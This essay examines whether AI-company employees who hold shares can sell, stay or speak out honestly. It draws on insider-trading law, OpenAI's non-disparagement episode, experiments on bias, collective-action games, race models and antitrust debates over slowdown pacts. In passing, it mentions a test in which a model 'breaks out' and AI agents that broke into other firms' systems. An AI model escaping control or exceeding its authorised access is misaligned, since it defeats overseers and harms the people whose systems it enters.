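The test result she saw on Tuesday might well be inside information, but her belief that AI will probably kill everyone is not, by itself. An outsider who reaches the same conclusion from public facts can sell, or bet that the price will fall, without breaking this law.

Most Anthropic employees must use prearranged selling plans, which are meant to keep what they know from affecting when they sell. An employee has to set up her plan in good faith, while she has no inside information. Sales under the plan are then generally lawful even if she has since learned something alarming.

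Suppose she makes her plan in January and sees the model break out in March, and her shares sell automatically in April. She has a legal defence because she didn't use the secret to choose the date. But by April she knows something her buyer doesn't, and she gains from his ignorance. Cicero thought it contrary to nature to take advantage of a neighbour's ignorance, and he would probably want her to cancel the sale. Insider trading law generally allows this because cancelling isn't a trade, though it may weaken her defence for earlier sales. The freedom to cancel also creates a loophole, because an employee with secret *good* news can cancel her plan and keep her shares.

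### Whether the prospectus is warning enough

Anthropic's prospectus warned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks, so an employee might say that her buyers had fair notice. Another lawsuit that Cicero describes offers an argument in her favor. Marcus Marius Gratidianus sold a house back to the man he had bought it from a few years earlier, without mentioning a legal burden on the property. His advocate argued that the buyer already knew about the burden and so hadn't been deceived. Cicero doesn't give the verdict, but the argument is a good one, because a seller doesn't wrong a buyer by leaving out what the buyer already knows.

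The warning helps her less if she knows much more than it tells the buyer. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Some Anthropic staff have been blunter. Evan Hubinger wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and isn't clearly on track to get one (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). That is much more than a buyer learns from hearing only that AI could be catastrophic.

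However, Hubinger's remarks are public, so a careful buyer could have read them too. Given the prospectus and statements like his, an ordinary employee probably has little left to tell buyers about the general danger, but neither source includes the test result.

A warning can mislead people if it describes as possible something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent company, pursue a claim that the company had warned of possible security problems without disclosing one it had already discovered.

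The warnings in a prospectus are written for potential investors, who can respond by paying less for the shares or not buying them. People who never buy shares face the same danger from the technology, but nobody compensates them for it.

### How shares can buy silence

An insider's duty to the public is less clear, because the public isn't a party to any sale. Diogenes is surely right that people don't have to tell everyone everything useful. An engineer needn't become a campaigner, and a company may have good reasons, including safety, to keep its designs secret. But taking money to keep quiet about a danger to other people's lives is worse than simply not mentioning it, and comes close to what Cicero meant by concealment.

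Unvested shares can discourage employees from criticising their company in public, even if nobody intends them to. Suppose an employee has $20 million in unvested shares, and criticising the company in public would raise her chance of losing them by 10 percentage points. Speaking would then cost her $2 million on average, even if her managers never threatened her or knew she was thinking of it.

A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI's became public on 17 May 2024, when the news site Vox described its terms (quoted in Willison, 2024). The agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all of her vested equity, meaning shares she had already earned.

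Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its AI became more powerful. He refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Refusing left him free to criticise OpenAI, but he still had a duty to keep its confidential information secret.

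OpenAI soon reversed its policy. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that on 18 May Sam Altman said the company had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he called the episode embarrassing and promised that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". His account then became harder to believe, because his signature was on documents that gave the company broad power over employees' equity, and Business Insider's *Documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024) describes further evidence that it had used the shares as leverage. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released most of them from the promise not to criticise.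 Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the shares he had been ready to lose.

OpenAI may well never have taken back anyone's vested shares, but we can learn little from that about how well the threat to do so worked. The company never has to carry out the threat if everybody signs and stays quiet. The public also couldn't infer much from the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024, because some may have kept quiet despite having a great deal to say.

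Employees can take some concerns to the authorities instead of the newspapers. American securities rules bar companies from using employee agreements to stop people reporting violations to the regulator. Since January 2026, a California law has also protected some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities.

### What Coxon gave up

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees must stay for six months before any shares vest, so he left two months before he would have received his first shares. He had previously worked at OpenAI and had spent three years in total on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. Nolan dates Coxon's resignation post to Monday 7 September, while Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* dates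 it to Tuesday. The post had more than 115 million views by Wednesday evening.

Coxon said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation for Anthropic. He still held shares in OpenAI, which might have given him some reason to damage its rival but mostly gave him a reason to keep quiet. He accused both companies of acting irresponsibly and suggested that the world might need a temporary ban on making models more capable. Such a ban would probably make his OpenAI shares less valuable.

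Much of his warning was opinion rather than secret information. He told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. Outsiders could have reached the same view. But he also claimed in his post that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press and admit their fears in private. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives the post at length in Turkish. The public depends on insiders for this kind of information but can't easily check it.

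### Burning one's equity for a 1% better chance

On the day Coxon announced his resignation, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, posted that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" if doing so raised humanity's odds of survival by 1%, according to Hindustan Times. Anyone who cares even slightly about strangers should accept that trade. If the 1% means one percentage point, it amounts to 80 million expected lives out of eight billion, so someone with $40 million in shares would pay 50 cents for each.

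Nobody can offer him that trade. The earlier estimate of a single worker's effect, after allowing for replacement, was about one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller. At that level, $40 million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, at $5,000 each. Most people would still think that a good use of money, but the offer is much harder to accept and closer to one an employee might really face.

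A purely selfish person who valued his own life at $10 million would pay only $100,000 for an extra percentage point of survival odds. So if someone with $40 million means what he says, he cares about other people or values his own life unusually highly. His colleagues and critics can also quote the statement back to him if he ever faces a real choice. But the statement can't show whether his shares affect his view of what would improve the odds. Even if he would willingly give up his shares for safety, owning them could make it easier for him to believe that safety depends on his company's success.

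Anthropic reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). One candidate wrote anonymously that they had answered honestly that they wouldn't be happy. Since candidates want the job and can guess which answer the company prefers, Anthropic learns rather little from those who say they would be happy.

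### How a stake affects judgement

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment in which 98 business students negotiated over a lawsuit that followed a road accident. The researchers randomly assigned each student to be the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, or the defendant. Both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each student then guessed how much a judge with the same evidence had awarded, and earned a reward for guessing accurately.

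The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs that received no special help, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's. About 35% of these pairs failed to settle within half an hour, although each side lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes of delay. In the other 23 pairs, the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average gap in these pairs was $4,676, and only 4% failed to settle.

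Just telling people about the bias didn't help in the researchers' earlier work. People expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively. They also found it in real negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, so it isn't confined to students.

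These students became biased within minutes of receiving a role at random. An AI employee chose her company, has worked there for longer, and may have millions of dollars at stake. She also never hears from a judge who knows the right answer. Still, the bias hasn't stopped everyone at these companies from believing in the danger. Someone who already expects a catastrophe may be more likely to be biased about whether her own work makes a difference, since it is convenient to believe that it doesn't. If so, she could try the students' exercise and write down the strongest reasons to think that it does. People who bet on a fall in AI shares have a financial reason to expect trouble, so they should write down the strongest reasons not to expect it.

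Many professions deal with biased advice by making advisers declare their interests. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that this can backfire. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail. It involved 147 students, some of whom had to estimate the value of six jars of coins after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. The others examined the jars closely and gave advice. The estimators always earned more for accuracy, but the advisers' pay varied:

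| How the adviser earned more | Average advice | Advice compared with the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| If the estimate was accurate | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| If the estimate was high, and the estimator didn't know this | $20.16 | $3.32 higher |
| If the estimate was high, and the estimator knew this | $24.16 | More than $7 higher |

The jars were worth $18.16 on average. When the estimators knew about the conflict of interest, the advisers exaggerated more than twice as much. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect listeners to apply, and that they may feel less guilty because the listener has been warned.

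Listeners don't seem to discount biased advice enough to protect themselves. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as how many people live in the United States, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Warning them that the suggestion came from somebody trying to push their answers up or down made no significant difference to its influence. The evidence that disclosure makes listeners worse off is weaker. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated a later study, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), and found that disclosure had little or no effect on the people receiving advice. They were no less accurate, but they didn't discount the advice any more either.

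An employee who begins a speech by mentioning her Anthropic shares has therefore not solved the problem, and might even feel freer to present the company favourably. She should mention them anyway, because her audience can't allow for an interest it doesn't know about. But the experiment applies less well if she is warning people about her own company, because the advisers exaggerated in the direction that paid them, while her warning would probably lower the value of her shares.

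### Insiders who warned while they held shares

Many people with a stake in these companies have spoken out, which counts against the charge that shares buy silence. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still leading a team at Anthropic, which was preparing to list. So did Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there and added in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow the automation of AI research.

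A stake may also help a person to be heard. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, and Nolan thought that this case was different because people who still worked at Anthropic confirmed some of what Coxon said. Their agreement was harder to dismiss as the grievance of someone who had left. Employees can also put their objections directly to the executives, who are more likely to listen to a colleague whose fortune depends on the same company. On the Saturday after Coxon's post, the heads of four of the biggest AI companies agreed that they needed to slow development. The warnings may have contributed, but the companies had also just spent a summer dealing with AI agents that had broken into other firms' systems. (Whether a resignation slows anything also depends on how other people respond to it.)

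This reply shows that owning shares doesn't silence everyone, but not how many people it does silence, because they are hard to count. The July letter was also easier to sign than some others would have been, because the signatories asked for ways to slow the whole industry, which needn't leave their own employers behind rivals. Hubinger's remark that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was more awkward for a company about to sell shares, so it is better evidence that people with a stake are free to speak.

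Holding shares can also make an audience more suspicious. Hindustan Times reports that some critics dismissed past warnings from AI executives as marketing stunts, and that President Trump hinted at other motives behind calls for a slower pace. Kokotajlo and Coxon are less open to that accusation because both were prepared to lose money. Coxon could have stayed two more months, collected his first shares, and published the same post in early November. But the public would then have heard from him only days before Anthropic's listing, and would have had one more reason to wonder why he had waited.

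## What happens when many people reason this way

An insider who wonders whether her departure would matter usually has colleagues wondering the same thing. Each may correctly conclude that leaving alone would matter very little, yet all may end up worse off than if they had left together.

### A game with a hundred insiders

Suppose 100 people work on a dangerous technology. By staying, each gains 1 unit and adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe in which each of them would lose 50 units. Staying therefore adds 0.05 units (0.001 × 50) to a person's own expected loss, so she comes out 0.95 units ahead, whatever the other 99 do.

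| Colleagues who stay | Her result if she stays | Her result if she leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 50 | −1.55 | −2.5 |
| 99 | −4 | −4.95 |

If everyone stays, the risk is 10% and each person nets −4, compared with 0 if everyone leaves. When one person stays, she gains 1, but each of the 100 people loses 0.05, for a total loss of 5. The village behind the dyke follows the same pattern. The game leaves out everybody who doesn't work for the company, so it greatly understates the harm.

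Now suppose the company replaces a leaver with probability *r*. Her departure saves the group 5 × (1 − *r*) on average and costs her 1, so it is worth its price to the group only if *r* is below 0.8. At 0.9, she gives up 1 to save the others 0.5. (If the newcomer's gain counts too, leaving is worthwhile at any *r* below 1, because the job's benefit then goes to somebody else and isn't lost.)

A company may be much less able to replace a group than one person. It might easily replace one engineer but struggle to replace a hundred. Suppose each of 100 insiders gains 1 by staying, and each filled job does 5 in harm, shared equally among them. Suppose also that the company would replace a lone leaver 95% of the time, but only half of the insiders if all of them left. Someone who leaves alone then gives up 1 to save the group an average of 0.25. If all 100 leave, each ends up with −2.5 instead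 of −4, so they are all better off.

### When leaving helps only if others leave

A company may also have more staff than it needs. Suppose nobody who leaves is replaced, and the company could lose 60 of the 100 without slowing down. Each departure after that lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, until the risk reaches zero when everyone has gone.

A purely selfish insider still stays, since even a departure that counts saves her only 0.125. An insider who cares about her colleagues' losses as much as her own stays if fewer than 60 others leave, because she would give up 1 and achieve nothing by leaving. If at least 60 others leave, her departure saves the group 12.5, so she leaves too. Such insiders face an assurance problem, in which each would leave if she were confident that enough others would too. All 100 could want the same outcome and still end up with −4 each, because nobody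 can improve matters by leaving alone.

How much assurance she needs depends on how much she cares about her colleagues. Suppose she expects either all the others to leave or none. If she counts everyone equally, she should leave if the chance that the others will is above 8% (1 ÷ 12.5). If she gives each colleague's losses a tenth of the weight of her own, leaving when the others do is worth about 1.36 to her, and she needs to be about 73% sure that they will. A credible sign that the others were ready to leave could therefore change the minds of fairly ordinary people. In the basic game, by contrast, someone who cares that little about her colleagues stays whatever the others do.

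Parfit called cases like the basic game "each-we dilemmas", because everyone ends up worse off if each person does what is better for herself. He didn't think this refuted self-interest as a theory of what is rational for one person, since nobody offers that theory as a rule for groups. He thought it was a much bigger problem for a morality on which people should put their own families first. If each insider stays to provide for her children, and the children bear the losses, every child ends up worse off. Parfit argued that because people are supposed to be able to follow a morality together, they should revise any morality that defeats its own aims when they all follow it. That weakens the defence that an engineer owes it to her family to take the money, at least where her colleagues could all agree to refuse it.

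Parfit distinguished political solutions, which change what people can do or what they gain by it, from psychological ones, which change what they want. In one psychological solution, people become reluctant to benefit from others' restraint without doing their share. An insider who feels this reluctance leaves once she is confident that enough others will, whereas a selfish insider always stays. Such a change in attitudes turns an each-we dilemma into an assurance problem, which is easier to solve.

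### Riding a bubble

Investors who think prices are far too high often keep their shares anyway. Dilip Abreu and Markus Brunnermeier explained why in *Bubbles and Crashes* (2003). In their model, the price of a share starts to outgrow the company's real value at a moment nobody can observe. Professional investors notice one after another, and none knows whether she is among the first or the last. The bubble bursts when enough of them have sold, or eventually on its own if too few sell.

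An investor who sells as soon as she notices misses the growth that is still to come. She does better to hold until

chance of a burst × share of the price she would lose = extra growth from holding

Suppose the price of an asset is growing 2% a month faster than its real value, and a burst would cut the price by 40%. An investor should hold as long as the chance of a burst is below 5% a month. Since other investors are waiting for the same reason, the bubble can survive long after all the professionals have noticed it. Each knows that prices are too high, but not how many others know it or when they will act. Even unimportant news can then end the bubble if it prompts enough investors to sell on the same day.

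In 1720 shares in the South Sea Company rose from about £130 to around £1,000, then fell below £200 by the end of the year. Peter Temin and Hans-Joachim Voth's *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (2004) uses the daily trades of Hoare's Bank in London to argue that the bank knew about the bubble and bought the shares anyway. The bank lent customers much less against South Sea shares than the market price, which suggests that it didn't trust the price. It still made a large profit by trading them on its own account.

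This shows that a well-informed investor can ride a bubble deliberately, but not that doing so is usually wise. Hoare's Bank is still in business, which is partly why historians can read its records. The Sword Blade Bank, closely tied to the South Sea Company, failed that September.

An engineer who plans to stay at an AI company until things become really dangerous is also betting on her timing, and she may not know how many colleagues have the same plan. But her position differs from that of Hoare's Bank, which escaped the crash by selling to buyers who then took the loss. In an extinction, an engineer who resigned the day before dies with everyone else, as does an investor who sold all her shares. Resigning or selling protects them only if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

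Informed investors cause the crash if they all sell at once, whereas informed engineers may prevent the catastrophe if they all leave at once. The engineers would therefore benefit from a public signal that helped them coordinate their exit, the kind of signal that bubble riders fear.

### Racing developers

Companies can be in the same position as their employees. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that AI developers increasingly agreed that they might need to slow down, but none could risk doing so alone.

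Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* (for enmity) measures how much the team minds losing.

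Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing just under *s* − 0.2. Its expected benefit from overtaking is then about *s* − 0.2, compared with *s* × (1 − *e*) from accepting defeat. It will accept defeat only if

*s* ≤ 0.2 ÷ *e*

If both teams think losing is as bad as a catastrophe (*e* = 1), the leader has to lower its safety level to 0.2 to win, so the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, the chance is 60%. If *e* is 0.2, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

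Extra teams usually add to the danger because they shrink the leader's lead. If each team's capability is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average lead is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Founding a careful company therefore usually increases the danger in this model, even if the company stays careful. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that knowing more about rivals can make a race more dangerous, since teams that know they are close have more reason to cut back on safety.

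In the model, safety is only a handicap, which Dario Amodei disputes. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he argues that a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices attract staff and customers. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

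Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is encouraging both races at once, which is a poor trade if the safety practices at the "top" are still inadequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a practice to seem a good fit for the company. Both effects could be real. Competition may well spread a safety test, because copying a rival's test takes little effort, but it is much less likely to spread a six-month delay.

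### Who leaves and who stays

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people can respond to an organisation that is getting worse by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He observed that the people who care most about quality often leave first, although their complaints might have done the most good.

Suppose ten managers vote on whether to delay a new model, and six are in favour. Two of the six then resign over safety, and the company replaces them with people who like its current pace. The next vote is six to four against a delay. Even if the two who resigned were right about the danger, they may have increased it by leaving.

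But resignations can also lead the employees who stay to speak up more. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, workers at several companies urged their executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times. One Anthropic employee wrote that he had taken "the group chat public". Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments, and encouraged those who remained to think about how to use their "leverage in staying". Some of that leverage depends on managers believing that these workers might leave.

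People who stay to exert influence can also lose it without noticing. Hirschman discussed James Thomson's account of American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, listened politely, and carried on as before. President Johnson once greeted an aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". As the policy got worse, each dissenter could feel it was even more important to stay. An engineer who stays at an AI company to influence it could ask what the company has done differently because of her.

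It is hard to say whether departures have removed the most worried people from Anthropic. Nolan reports that most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and that the company has at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it has grown. Hiring may explain that struggle better than resignations do. If 200 worried early employees had all stayed, they would now be about 4% of a workforce of more than 5,000.

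### Joseph Rotblat leaves the bomb project

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, because he thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. He followed his mentor, James Chadwick, to Los Alamos in 1944. Over dinner at the Chadwicks' house that March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat calls this "a disagreeable shock" in *Rotblat Account*.

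Rotblat didn't leave at once. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he was unhappy about the work but thought the Germans might still find a shortcut. Late in 1944 he learned that they had abandoned their project long before, and he resigned. The authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone, according to an interview record at Digital Commonwealth. Security officers had a thick dossier that accused him of spying, and his belongings disappeared on the train journey home (Pugwash History, *Rotblat*, 2009).

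*Retrospective*, John Holdren's obituary of Rotblat, describes him as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Many of his colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb, but they stayed after that threat had gone. Rotblat later wrote that some were curious to see whether the bomb would work, some wanted to put off debating its use until after the first test, and others feared for their careers. The test took place in July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

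Joseph Rotblat's resignation from the Manhattan Project didn't stop the bomb, and because he couldn't explain it, it could hardly persuade anyone else to follow. He later spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons with the Pugwash organisation, with which he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Having left the project probably gave him an authority he would otherwise have lacked.

An AI researcher can usually explain publicly why she is leaving, so her departure is more likely to influence her colleagues than Rotblat's was when he left the Manhattan Project. But she may have to give up a fortune, which Rotblat did not. His case also suggests that people who promise themselves they will leave when their original justification disappears often find another reason to stay.

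### Shareholders as voters

Ordinary savers can make a dangerous technology harder to regulate without working on it or intending to help it. Suppose a woman has $200,000 in her pension, a quarter of it in companies that depend on AI. A law that cut the value of those companies by a fifth would cost her $10,000. She would see that loss in her next statement, but not any catastrophe the law prevented. If tens of millions of voters own such pensions, politicians may hesitate to pass the law even if they would be willing to defy a few executives.

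Each saver contributes almost nothing to this, much like an insider in the game. Together, savers could still have a large effect, because AI has driven much of the past year's rise in share prices, as Hindustan Times reports.

However, owning shares doesn't always make people oppose caution. For *Valuing Peace* (2019), Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israeli voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before the 2015 election and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. The participants became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process, apparently because they became more aware of the economic risks of conflict.

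A saver who owns a little of every company, including AI developers, might support rules to prevent an AI disaster, since an epidemic engineered with AI would damage nearly all of those companies. An employee whose wealth is in one AI developer has less reason to support such rules. Shareholders are likely to oppose a rule most strongly when it would lower share prices immediately and the disaster still seems remote.

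### What the AI workers asked for

In July, about 1,200 AI company employees, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) within a day or so. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

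The signatories asked for a way to slow down, but did not say that anyone should use it yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign without agreeing that it was time to slow down. For the same reason, we can't tell from the number of signatures how many employees wanted an immediate slowdown.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. Investors riding a bubble lack it, and so do worried employees who have never discussed their worries with each other. Common knowledge can solve an assurance problem by convincing people that enough others are ready to act. It helps much less in the basic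 game, where a selfish insider stays even if she knows what everyone else thinks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. He warned that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

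### Why a slowdown can look like a cartel

Six days later, four users of AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between competitors to restrict trade. They argue that Amodei's essay offered an agreement that his rivals publicly accepted in their posts (Legal 500, 2026, *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)*). The complaint includes Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from antitrust law, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

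Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving their collective action problems. Four bakeries might all like to bake less bread and charge more for it, but each fears that the others will cheat, and the public benefits from that distrust. A pact among companies to slow AI has the same structure, but the public might benefit from the pact if the technology is as dangerous as its makers say.

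The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. The law firm Vinson & Elkins, cited by Legal 500, thinks that companies may test models jointly and share information about threats, but that an agreement to slow innovation would be hard to defend. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that existing protections for joint research only partly cover such agreements. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating in mid-November whether such cooperation needs special protection.

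Many people distrust the AI companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that costly regulation would protect large companies such as Anthropic from new competitors.

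A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe could also enjoy having fewer competitors. But rules that help a company may still be good ones, just as strict maintenance rules may be good even if an airline with new aircraft gains from them. A law that set the pace of development would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying the law instead of making a pact with their rivals.

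### Pledges, joint departures and laws

Insiders in the basic game could each pledge to leave once enough others have signed. If nobody replaces those who leave, 21 signatures are enough to make every signer slightly better off than if all 100 had stayed (−3.95 instead of −4). But each signer would do better still if someone else signed in her place. Requiring all 100 signatures removes the temptation to let others sign instead, because the pledge has no effect without hers, but it also lets any one person block it.

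The same thing can happen to a pledge between companies. Anthropic's first promise to slow down applied only if every rival did the same. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* (Tech Trenches) objects that Anthropic would never have to slow down, because at least one rival would always refuse.

In November, Anthropic took some smaller steps without waiting for its rivals. Besides the six-week training delay, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original schedule, although a false statement about it in the prospectus would have been legally risky. Outside evaluators could help, but Mowshowitz writes that AI companies have not given them the full access promised.

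Employees could also threaten to leave together. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just fired. He was back within days. The threat was unusually easy to make, because Microsoft had offered them jobs and OpenAI's collapse would have made their shares worth much less. A walkout over safety would require employees to act against their financial interests. More might join if a fund guaranteed their salaries for a year and they agreed beforehand on what would trigger the walkout, such as the release of a model that had failed a particular test. Even then, a walkout at only the most careful company might help a less careful one overtake it.

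With a law, insiders don't need to trust one another. Suppose a safety rule reduces the risk each person adds in the basic game from 0.1 to 0.01 percentage points. All 100 can then stay, the total risk is 1%, and each nets 0.5 instead of −4. They would be better off with the rule even if complying lowered each person's payoff by 4.

Amodei's essay of 30 November outlines such a law, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. Regulators could block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, and an expert agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants to hold back models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match, but he doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

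Some critics want much more. Nolan reports that on the day of Anthropic's listing, over 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on using AI to autonomously build more powerful AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first. An American law would not bind Chinese companies, so how much it could safely slow American companies depends on the size of their lead. The accord that Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September is voluntary, so each company can still race if it expects the others to.

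### Profiting until a limit exists

Karpf (2026) writes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". In his view, people whose moral concerns conflict with their financial interests can't be relied on to restrain themselves.

It isn't necessarily hypocritical to support a binding limit while profiting in its absence, just as people can campaign for higher taxes without paying extra in the meantime. A person who supports such a limit wants it to apply to her too, which partly answers the Kantian objection that she is exempting herself from a rule she wants others to follow.

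But consistency doesn't excuse the harm she does while she waits. Someone who campaigns for a lower speed limit outside a school still shouldn't drive past it at 60 miles an hour while waiting for the council to agree. In the basic game, the group loses 5 if she stays, whether or not a law is on its way. Waiting for the law is a better excuse if leaving on her own would achieve nothing, as when a company has plenty of spare staff.

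She might also stay because she can help get the law passed. In the example above, the safety rule is worth 4.5 to each insider, or 450 in total. If nobody would replace her, her staying does a net harm of 4 (5 to the group, less the 1 she gains). The benefit offsets that harm if staying raises the chance of the rule by about 0.9 percentage points more than leaving would. A chief executive who can tell Congress that his company would accept the rule might have that much influence. A junior engineer might do more for the rule by resigning publicly.

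An employee's support for a limit is more convincing if it costs her money. If she has $40 million in shares and backs a bill that would cut their price by 30%, she stands to lose $12 million if it passes. Another employee might favour limits in general but oppose every actual bill as badly drafted until her shares have vested. She may be honest, since many bills are badly drafted, but outsiders would struggle to tell.
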